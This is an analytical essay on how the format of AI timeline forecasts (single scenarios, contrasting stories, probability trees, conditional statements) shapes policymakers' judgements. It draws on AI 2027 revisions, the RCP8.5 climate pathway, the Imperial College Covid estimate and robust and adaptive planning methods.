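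The official's estimate has ranged from 21% to 38%, although the official has learned nothing about how AI works. An adviser who describes three ways that AI could arrive early and then mentions that it might take longer makes early arrival seem more likely without saying anything false.

Unpacking affects professionals too. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men trained to plan searches for lost people, who had each been a planner in about 26 searches on average. They looked at a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing and estimated the chances that he was inside the marked search area and that he had left it. Half then gave probabilities for five parts of the area, and the other half for five places where he could have got out. Finally, everyone repeated the first estimate.

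The planners who had considered the exits raised their estimate that he had left from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered the inside of the area lowered it from 16% to 14%. These shifts are small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken into parts. But the most experienced planners were no less prone to this error, and it can slow a search. According to Hill, the most common reason searchers take too long to find someone is that the person left the area and the planners didn't widen the search soon enough. The US Coast Guard calls getting stuck on one version of events "scenario lock".

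Unpacking can also lower an estimate. When researchers broke "death from a natural cause" into components that seemed unlikely in themselves, students gave it a lower probability than the plain phrase. Similarly, a reader who finds AI catastrophe fairly plausible may find it less so after reading a story that involves swarms of microscopic robots. How much a detailed story raises an estimate therefore depends on how believable the reader finds its details, which may differ a lot between readers in a laboratory and readers in a finance ministry.

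### Several futures at once

Scenario planners reply that they never offer a single story. Their consultants tell clients that imagining many futures will make them less sure of the one they expect. Philip Tetlock tested this idea on political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Econlib (2006) calls the outcome an exception to the book's main finding. That finding, as LeCompte's review summarises it, was that over twenty years open-minded and self-critical experts, whom Tetlock called "foxes", consistently forecast better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

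In the exercises, specialists worked through the paths to several possible futures, for Canada and for Japan, and judged how likely each was. The futures excluded one another and together covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises they added up to more. The foxes inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs did, apparently because they were more willing to take each story seriously.

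Support theory explains how an expert's probabilities for separate futures can add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are three futures, and when the expert concentrates on any one of them, it has a support of 40 against 50 for a vague "anything else". Each future then gets a probability of 40/90, or 44%, and the three add up to 133%.

Dividing each probability by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but it doesn't restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert gave the status quo 70% and two kinds of upheaval 20% and 10%. Scenario work might raise these to 75%, 50% and 35%, which add up to 160%. After rescaling, the status quo has only 47%, so almost a quarter of the total probability has moved to upheaval. In Tetlock's field that tends to produce worse forecasts, because the status quo usually continues. His team later trained forecasters for a geopolitical tournament, and in the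 module on scenarios it told them to consider more possibilities but warned them against predicting too much change.

That warning is harder to apply to AI, because most of the benchmark forecasts that Todd scored predicted too little change. An exercise that shifts probability towards upheaval might have made those forecasts more accurate, though only by luck.

Other researchers have found benefits that Tetlock's sums don't capture. Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that contrasting scenarios can use one bias to counter another. If a detailed story makes its outcome seem more plausible, several such stories with different outcomes should make people less sure of any one. He reported experiments in which scenarios widened the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reported in 1996 that contrasting scenarios also widened people's forecasts.

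These findings are compatible with Tetlock's. The same exercise could easily widen people's ranges, which helps those who are overconfident, as most officials are, and also lead them to divide up the possibilities wrongly, so that their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Several stories could help a minister accept that AI might arrive in 2030 or 2060, but she shouldn't judge how likely each one is from her impressions of it.

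A second story has little effect unless it competes with the first. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which people saw data on whether firefighters who took more risks did their jobs better. Some people had to explain why risk-takers would do better, and others why they would do worse. Even after learning that the data were invented, people believed in the relationship they had explained more strongly than a group that had explained nothing did. Explaining the opposite relationship in writing reduced this bias considerably but didn't remove it. Thinking through both possibilities before seeing any data was equally effective.

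Later experiments on sports predictions found that almost any plausible alternative could weaken the influence of the first explanation. An adviser could therefore describe both a fast future and a slow one before showing a minister the latest test scores, so that she doesn't interpret them through whichever story she read first. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same dates, so the second gives readers no reason to doubt the timing of the first.

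In their own two experiments, Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why employees at a burger chain kept stealing food. Unlike the earlier tasks, this one offered no list of possible answers. People who wrote several explanations produced more detailed alternatives and were more willing to delay acting while they gathered information. But there was also an opposite effect, because someone with several good explanations may feel they need no more information.

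More recent evidence is less favourable. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make their forecasts of product demand worse. People tended to concentrate on the scenario that matched the latest change in sales and neglect the other. If officials do the same with AI, contrasting scenarios will widen their thinking least when they most need it, because after a year of rapid progress they would read CFG's ten endings and remember the fast ones.

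### Branches that carry probabilities

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives some readers an AI forecast as a conditional tree and others the same forecast as a timeline, so the evidence on trees has to come from related tasks.

Unlike in a set of stories, the probabilities at each fork of a tree must add up to 100%, so a tree can't show the inflated totals in Tetlock's exercises. But the author's choice of branches still affects the numbers. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved all that probability to the branch for other causes, but even experienced mechanics moved far too little of it.

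The economists' survey on AI and growth may have a milder version of this problem. Economists had to spread 100% over slow, moderate and rapid progress, and gave rapid progress 14%. Support theory suggests that this figure depends partly on the choice of categories. If the survey had split rapid progress into two kinds, their combined total would probably have been higher, though nobody can know by how much without asking.

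Search planners have used this structure for decades. They give a probability to each part of the search area and another to "the rest of the world", and revise them all after each search that finds no one. If the probability for the rest of the world starts too low, it stays too low for a long time. Suppose a search of any part of the area has an 80% chance of finding a person who is there. If the planners began with a 5% chance that the hunter had left, then after a fruitless search of the whole area that chance would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. If they had begun with 20%, it would be 56%, and they would start looking elsewhere.

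A tree of AI scenarios needs a catch-all branch for developments its author hasn't named, and the author should set that branch's probability before describing the others. Events that fit none of the named branches should raise this probability. A minister who sees it rising has a reason to ask for a new tree.

Whether a tree gives its numbers as probabilities or counts also matters. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many biases disappear when people reason with counts. The conjunction fallacy is one of three biases at the centre of his dispute with Kahneman and Tversky, according to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 results partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than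 the first, but 65% of the students made it larger. When the researchers asked for the number out of 100 men instead, 25% made the mistake. When they also began by asking how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did.

An adviser could describe the minister's tree as 100 possible futures. In 80 of them there is no slowdown, and the milestone arrives by 2035 in 48 of those. In the other 20 there is a verified slowdown, and the milestone arrives by 2035 in two of those. The minister can easily see that few of the slowdown futures reach the milestone by 2035, and can add 48 and 2 to get the overall chance, 50 in 100, without knowing any probability theory.

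Counts may lead readers to give very small risks too much weight. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about murder cases where the defendant claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A minister who reads that AI causes a catastrophe in "one future in 1,000" may picture that one future and give it more weight than she would give a 0.1% chance.

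## When a conditional statement is repeated without its condition

A conditional forecast is useful to a minister only if the number is reported with its condition. Most people hear a forecast second-hand, from a newspaper or a colleague, and anyone who passes it on can leave the condition out. Three well-known cases show what happens to the condition: *AI 2027* and the dates its authors have published since, a climate pathway called RCP8.5, and a March 2020 estimate of how many people Covid could kill.

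### Six sets of dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have revised their medians repeatedly since the scenario came out in April 2025. The table combines figures from two AI Futures Project posts with those in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026). AGI again means AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The automated coder milestone is narrower, and is reached when a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI.

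| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

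The dates moved later for nine months and then earlier again. Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared. The move back to 2035 reversed only four of those 29 years.

The condition on these dates is unclear. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project described its main forecasts as being about "what will happen in the world", which sounds unconditional. In August Lifland and colleagues clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November the group changed its wording again, to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

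The August and November conditions aren't quite the same. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that their medians were later than their most likely year partly because of possible shocks. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. None of the three is a deliberate slowdown, so November's condition allows for them, while August's seems to exclude at least some. The group may have meant the same thing both times, but a reader can't be sure that every row of the table uses the same condition.

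### A headline and its brackets

On 10 November 2026, the group published a much bigger revision. The evaluator METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4%.

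In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Lifland did not expect even an automated coder until 2030. All six now agree on 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

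The sentence with the forecast gives the condition about a slowdown in brackets. The headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition.

To see how much the condition in brackets matters, suppose a minister takes "likely" to mean 65%. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival in 2027 to 5%.

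0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 5% = 47%

She would then consider the event in the headline slightly less likely than not, even though she agrees with every number in the forecast. The omission is also odd because the next paragraph of the authors' post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a reader who believes the explosion *will* happen in 2027 has little reason to support either.

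Readers who went past the headline mostly kept the condition. Two days later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran a long article on the update, *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026). The rest of the headline says, without the condition, that a superhuman AI researcher may come next year. The body states the condition in full and warns that METR's 80% is a subjective guess and that METR had removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

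The error was in the site's one-line summary, which reported that the group had brought its forecast forward by five months. The five months actually measure how far AI's contribution to research is ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Kokotajlo's own date for the superhuman researcher had moved by about a year, since in August he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the number but keeps the condition. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and adds that the dates would be later if companies or governments decided to slow down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

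### What other people made of 2027

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected newspapers that had compared the old most likely year with new medians. It also noted that several newspapers had implied that the authors were confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027, and that several had mistaken Lifland's later date, shown on the group's forecasting website, for Kokotajlo's.

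The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as the most likely year in the original forecast, but then reports a delay of about three years and a "revised prediction" of 2034 for superintelligence. The comparison is misleading because the date on the website came from running the group's model once with every input set to Lifland's middle value. That date was neither the mode nor the median of the forecast, and a single run like this can give a noticeably different year from the median of many runs. The article makes the comparison even though it quotes Kokotajlo's explanation that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

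eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said *AI 2027* had predicted that fully autonomous coding "would likely occur by 2027". This turned a claim about the most likely year into a claim that the milestone would probably arrive by then. In April 2025, Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030.

Press coverage also obscured the scenario's two endings. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a May 2025 interview with Kokotajlo by the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025), carried the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the endings, and does so in 2030. A *Guardian* report, as reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, kept most of the condition by describing a scenario of "unchecked" AI development.

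Gary Marcus took one of the later revisions for a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was roughly fair, since Kokotajlo's median had reached 2030. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". Early in 2026 Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, Lifland told AXRP, and more for the whole term. Marcus had complained that the scenario lacked odds, but he treated an outcome that was less likely than not as if it had been ruled out.

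Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled. He called for a rethink of American economic and AI policy around later dates. Had the White House followed that advice, it would have had to reverse itself within about a year, when the same forecasters moved their date to 2027. Sarma and colleagues treated the revisions more proportionately. They note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later, but give more weight to the shift to earlier dates in all of the surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

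Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese AI.

*se gyges response to ai 2027*, by a pseudonymous critic, counts this as a complete failure by the *AI 2027* team to get a pause taken seriously. That seems harsh. American officials worried about a race with China long before 2025, and Vance's "I don't know" about a pause at least didn't rule one out. He had also read the story accurately. In *AI 2027*, China is a few months behind, and the good ending depends on America slowing down briefly while it still leads. The story has no branch in which both countries stop early, so Vance couldn't have taken that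 idea from it. *AI 2040*, by the same group, later added that branch.

### How much was the readers' fault

The title of AI 2027 contributed a lot to the misunderstanding. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped to fix people's attention on the exact year, more than the team had expected. The title gives a year without a probability or a condition, and it is the part that people repeat.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said from the start that the story was uncertain. Their foreword called it one of many possible futures, and the launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the foreword did not explain until 22 November 2025 that 2027 was the most likely year and that the medians were later. Almost a million people visited the site within a few weeks of the launch in April, so most early readers never saw that explanation.

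The authors and reporters are probably about equally to blame for the confusion of mode with median. The figures were available, and *The Independent* quoted the sentence that should have prevented the confusion, but the authors had given those figures little prominence. Reporters were more to blame for mistaking Lifland's date for Kokotajlo's, because the website had a label next to the graph. Even so, the group fixed the problem by displaying Kokotajlo's figures, sensibly reasoning that he is the one people have heard of.

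The forecasters are mostly responsible for the missing "if". Reporters can't preserve a condition that the forecasters didn't spell out until August 2026. By November the forecasters had spent a year explaining that 2027 was never a firm prediction, yet they chose a headline with "After All" in it, which suggests that it was. They were in a hurry, and said so, because they thought the news was urgent, but the condition would have added only a few words.

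### Business as usual

In the climate case, specialists left out the condition among themselves before the press was much involved. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that modellers agreed on around 2010 as common inputs for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The team that built the pathway assumed no climate policy, a large population, slow technical progress and a huge expansion of coal. About nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios that existed at the time had lower emissions.

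Climate modellers used the RCP8.5 pathway without its description. Of the four pathways, it most obviously lacked climate policy, which made it a natural contrast to the lower ones, and strong heating produces effects that are easy to tell from natural variation. Many papers on the impacts of climate change called it "business as usual", which implies that having no climate policy is the normal course of events and that the high end of the no-policy range is the middle.

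In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to calling the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". They wrote that it requires coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They expected policies already in place to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to keep RCP8.5 as a worst case and stop presenting it as the likely outcome.

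Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed later that year, arguing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it remained the most useful pathway up to 2050. That is a reasonable defence of using RCP8.5 to plan a few decades ahead. But all four pathways are close together in their early years, so a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence for a coal boom in 2080.

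In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on "gold standard science" that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Many scientists opposed the order because it gave political appointees more say over the research that agencies may rely on. But their position on RCP8.5 was weak, because the complaint had come from their own journals.

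The order was also selective about the condition. RCP8.5 describes a future without climate policy. It has become less likely partly because renewable energy got cheaper and governments adopted climate policies, many of which the same administration was dismantling.

The scientists who design these inputs have since replaced the old high scenario with one that has lower emissions, for use in the next generation of climate models. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in the 8.5 pathways implausible because of cheaper renewables, existing policy and recent trends. The change came about fifteen years after the pathway was built, and for most of that time people had read a large body of research on floods, harvests and heat deaths as a forecast.

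### Half a million deaths

The Imperial College case is the clearest example, because the original report stated the condition. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The team assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in people's behaviour, and called that assumption unlikely in the report.

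Simple arithmetic gives most of the figure. The team expected 81% of people to catch the virus if nobody acted to stop it, and 0.9% of those infected to die. In a population of about 65 million, that is 0.81 × 0.009 × 65 million, or roughly 470,000 deaths, and the full simulation gave a little more. The team also modelled measures that would roughly halve the deaths and stricter ones that would cut them much further.

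Britain locked down a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Several commentators reported that he had slashed his forecast from 500,000. The next day he explained on Twitter that the assessment hadn't changed. The smaller number was for an epidemic with the new restrictions and the larger one for an epidemic without them. For years afterwards, critics still cited the 510,000 as a failed prediction.

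Nobody could test that prediction, because its condition never came true. But the United States had recorded more than a million Covid deaths by mid-2022 despite restrictions and vaccines, which makes 2.2 million deaths without either seem much more plausible than critics claimed.

Ferguson's lower forecast, of no more than 20,000 deaths if Britain imposed restrictions, did fail. Britain imposed them and still passed 20,000 deaths before the end of April 2020. A critic who kept the conditions straight would have had a good case against him, but hardly anyone made it because the larger number was more appealing to attack.

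Supporters of lockdown could misuse the estimate too. It was conditional on both no government measures and no change in people's behaviour, but people had begun to stay at home before the law required it. Anyone who compares the actual death toll with 510,000 therefore credits the lockdown with the effect of precautions that frightened people took on their own.

### Where the "if" held on

Many of the first reports on *AI 2027* and the Imperial estimate were more careful than later ones. People dropped the condition, or lost track of which quantity they had, once there was a second number to compare with the first (a later median against 2027, or 20,000 deaths against 510,000). Two bare numbers are quick to compare, and mentioning that their conditions differ spoils the story of an expert who changed his mind. The condition on RCP8.5 was lost earlier, when one group of specialists passed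 its work to another that needed only the emissions.

RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* also both lost a second qualifier, that they were at the high end of a range. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of its kind, and Scott Alexander described *AI 2027* as about an 80th percentile for speed. Both names consist largely of a number, with no indication that it is at the high end.

Putting the condition in the name is not enough either, since people repeated Imperial's "unmitigated" figure without that word. The same estimate was presented more effectively in Washington on 31 March 2020, when the White House coronavirus team showed two curves on one slide, projecting 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without intervention and 100,000 to 240,000 with it. Anyone who copied the slide copied both ranges, and reporters generally understood that the lower one assumed people would follow the guidance.

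It also helped that Trump had a use for the condition. For months afterwards he repeated that up to 2.2 million Americans would have died if he had done nothing, and his claim of success depended on the "if". He left out the part about people changing their own behaviour, which would have weakened that claim. Ferguson's critics wanted to show that his prediction had failed, which was harder to do if they included the condition.

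An adviser can't choose who repeats a forecast or why, but she can present its branches together, as on that slide. Lifland and colleagues could have similarly included the condition in their headline. "Unless companies slow down, AI will probably automate AI research in 2027" is one word longer than the one they used. An editor could still cut the condition, but would have to do it on purpose.

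## Which formats lead to policies that hold up across futures

Officials who understand a forecast and its condition still have to choose a policy that will work in whichever future occurs. Researchers have rarely tested whether the format of the forecast affects that choice. Phadnis et al. (2017) looked for earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two measured confidence and reached conflicting conclusions. In the third, students who used scenarios were less swayed by how a choice was worded and rated their own decisions more highly, but those ratings don't show that their decisions were better.

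### A fishery with two displays

The closest comparison of scenarios with forecasts comes from a study of fishery management. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that had to meet several goals at once. According to Columbia Climate School's project description of the same name, participants learned that scientists disagreed about basic facts, such as how many fish people could catch each year without running down the stock.

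Each participant used a computer dashboard to see how different policies would perform. The team randomly assigned people to a display built around scenarios or one built around forecasts, and only the forecast display included probabilities. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the design in a talk that Maven's Notebook reported in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The team had identified 18 of the 79 possible policy combinations as having a relatively high expected value, meaning good results on average. Five of those were also robust, meaning they did well over a wide range of futures.

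The scenario and forecast groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found a policy with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though they had the probabilities in front of them.

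That is evidence for scenario planning, but it is limited. A participant who trusted the probabilities and cared only about the average result had little reason to prefer the five robust policies to the other 13. The scenario group gained protection against bad luck and sacrificed very little for it in this fishery, because all five robust policies also did well on average. Governments preparing for AI may have to give up more. We can't tell from the experiment whether people who read scenarios would also give up far too much to avoid a worst case.

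According to Columbia Climate School, the researchers originally expected scenarios to help people discover an adaptive strategy missing from their initial options. The published result is narrower and concerns which option people chose after the two groups explored in much the same way. Neither group read a single detailed story or a conditional tree, so the experiment did not test those formats.

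Another fisheries study, *The Forecast Trap*, uses a classic management problem to show that choosing the models with the best forecasting scores can lead to clearly worse real-world results. This can happen because a score measures accuracy across the whole range of outcomes, while a decision may depend on accuracy in one small part of it.

### Finding the futures that break a plan

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed as an alternative to predict-then-act planning, is a systematic way to search for futures in which a plan would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

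The analysts began with the agency's 2005 plan to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, which had not considered climate change. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the original best estimate.

The analysts then used a computer model to test the plan in 200 futures, which differed in six respects, including the climate and how well the agency met its recycling goals. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.

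Next they looked for what the failures had in common. The plan failed when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. Analysts call this step scenario discovery. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe it as a method that defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails. CFG chose its ten AI endings before any particular policy was proposed, whereas these analysts described only the futures in which one plan failed.

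Finally, the agency considered changes and the analysts ran the new versions through the same 200 futures.

| Plan | Futures in which it failed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original plan, fixed for 25 years | nearly 120 |
| Original plan, checked every five years and corrected if necessary | about 30 |
| Checked plan, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |
| Every early improvement, fixed for 25 years | almost none |

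The plan with regular checks starts with the same actions as the original. Every five years, the agency compares projected supply with projected demand and acts if the gap exceeds a preset limit. This change alone removed about three-quarters of the failures. Making every improvement at once removed nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out, so the agency chose the third plan. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change accepted it.

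The same method gave a different answer from the usual one in a Washington dispute over terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress passed a law under which the government would cover very large losses if insurers offered terrorism policies again. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, and members wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money.

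CBO and the Treasury concluded that renewing the federal terrorism insurance law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts ran their model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities, including every level of compensation from nothing to the full loss, so they didn't have to predict what Congress would do. The results depended most on the chance of an attack costing over $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. At almost any level of compensation above zero, renewal saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the law, though it might have done so without RAND's help.

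A legislator could use that finding without forecasting terrorism or what Congress would do. The finding is conditional (renewal saves money unless the uninsured would get almost nothing), and a member of Congress is unusually well placed to judge that condition.

### Plans with a sell-by date

The water agency's five-yearly check is a simple form of a planning method that *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) developed for the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. Planners first define success. For the area around the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, this meant no floods for a century, water shortages at most once in ten years and no harm to nature.

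For each possible action, the planners then find the tipping point, the conditions under which the action would stop meeting the definition of success. They estimate when those conditions would arise in many simulated futures, and call this the action's sell-by date. Existing Dutch policy would probably last about 30 years, and modest improvements would add roughly ten more. The planners draw the actions as lines on something like a metro map, so the government can see which others it can switch to when one reaches its tipping point.

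They also choose which facts officials will monitor (signposts) and which values will set off a prepared response (triggers). A response might protect the plan, correct it or take advantage of a new opportunity. If the plan's assumptions have clearly failed, the response is to plan again from the start.

Haasnoot and colleagues say that the date of a tipping point only has to be roughly right. An estimate of 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest is good enough. That is still a distribution of dates, so planners who use triggers still need timelines, but they can use much rougher ones than someone who has to commit to a single plan today.

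The map also shows which decisions can't wait, because some actions rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch could raise the lake so that water keeps draining out by gravity, or keep its present level and install much larger pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water for droughts. The AI Futures Project found a similar problem in its own plan, where a treaty with China would depend on inspection technology whose development had to start years earlier.

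Evidence that the method works is hard to get. Haasnoot and colleagues quote other planning researchers, who observed in 1993 that following one plan over time can't prove a planning method effective unless a rival plan runs in parallel. Haasnoot and colleagues' own test on the Rhine delta was a simplified illustration, so the case for triggers rests mostly on models and arithmetic.

### How much the date matters

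Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. To illustrate with invented losses, suppose a government can prepare fully for transformative AI now, wait, or take cheap first steps and do more when agreed triggers occur.

| Policy | Loss if AI arrives fast | Loss if AI arrives slowly | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
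| Prepare fully now | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare in stages | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Preparing in stages has a largest regret of 15, far below that of the other policies. It is never the best policy in hindsight, because full preparation beats it if AI comes fast and waiting beats it if AI comes slowly.

A minister who prefers probabilities can compare expected losses instead. If p is the chance that AI arrives fast, they are:

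Prepare fully now = 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

Wait = 100p

Prepare in stages = 25p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 15p

Staged preparation is better than waiting when p is above about 12% (10 + 15p < 100p), and better than full preparation when p is below about 67% (10 + 15p < 40 − 30p). An adviser who says 20% and one who says 60% can therefore recommend the same policy. More work on the timeline would help only if it might move someone's estimate outside that range.

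Some forecasters are probably outside this range. If "fast" means before 2033, Kokotajlo's distribution as Ord described it gave about 63%, just inside the upper limit. LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2033 may well be under 12%. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would put it above 67%. These forecasts use different milestones, and the losses are made up, but it is plausible that the exact date matters mainly to people at either end of the range.

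The result also depends on the triggers working in time. Ord warns that clarity about AI may come too late, which would mean that the table's loss of 25 for staged preparation in the fast future is too low. If late triggers raised that loss above 50, full preparation would have the smaller maximum regret. At 78, staged preparation would not have the lowest expected loss for any value of p.

The loss from preparing too early is just as disputed. Sarma and colleagues give the argument that it is small, because expert staff and monitoring systems are useful whenever AI arrives. They also give the reply that badly designed early rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research, a loss that can't be measured. The reply adds that if the catastrophe is large enough, almost any precaution can look justified. A critic of early regulation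 would replace the 40 in the table with a much higher number, which would further weaken the case for full preparation.

### Which AI policies can wait for a trigger

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies by how much they depend on a timeline. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods very different from today's. Their examples are technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on when it arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that it will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it won't. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption.

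They also suggest that different policies should respond to different evidence.

| Area | When governments should act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and talent | Continuously | These investments take years to mature, and stopping and starting is expensive |
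| Jobs and training | When wages, productivity or layoffs visibly change | Officials can measure the effects and adjust their response |

For security, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which in the invented table means preparing fully now. For jobs, waiting for evidence works only if disruption takes years. Better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers can carry between jobs all take years to legislate and set up, so work on them can't wait until layoffs begin, even if other jobs policies can wait for evidence.

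Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking plans that assume a long timeline: AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to apply. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed at Anthropic, but that is an estimate of acceleration, not of the share of research that AI does, so an official couldn't use it to tell whether the trigger had been met. "Substantially automated" would also fail the clairvoyance test that Scoblic and Tetlock set for forecasting questions.

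Sarma and colleagues warn against letting any of their indicators trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They would rather have officials watch several indicators and meet to reassess.

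Those meetings would have to be frequent. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September it had reached 94%, according to Todd's review. An annual assessment could have missed the whole change, and Sarma and colleagues say that annual reviews will be too slow if AI develops quickly.

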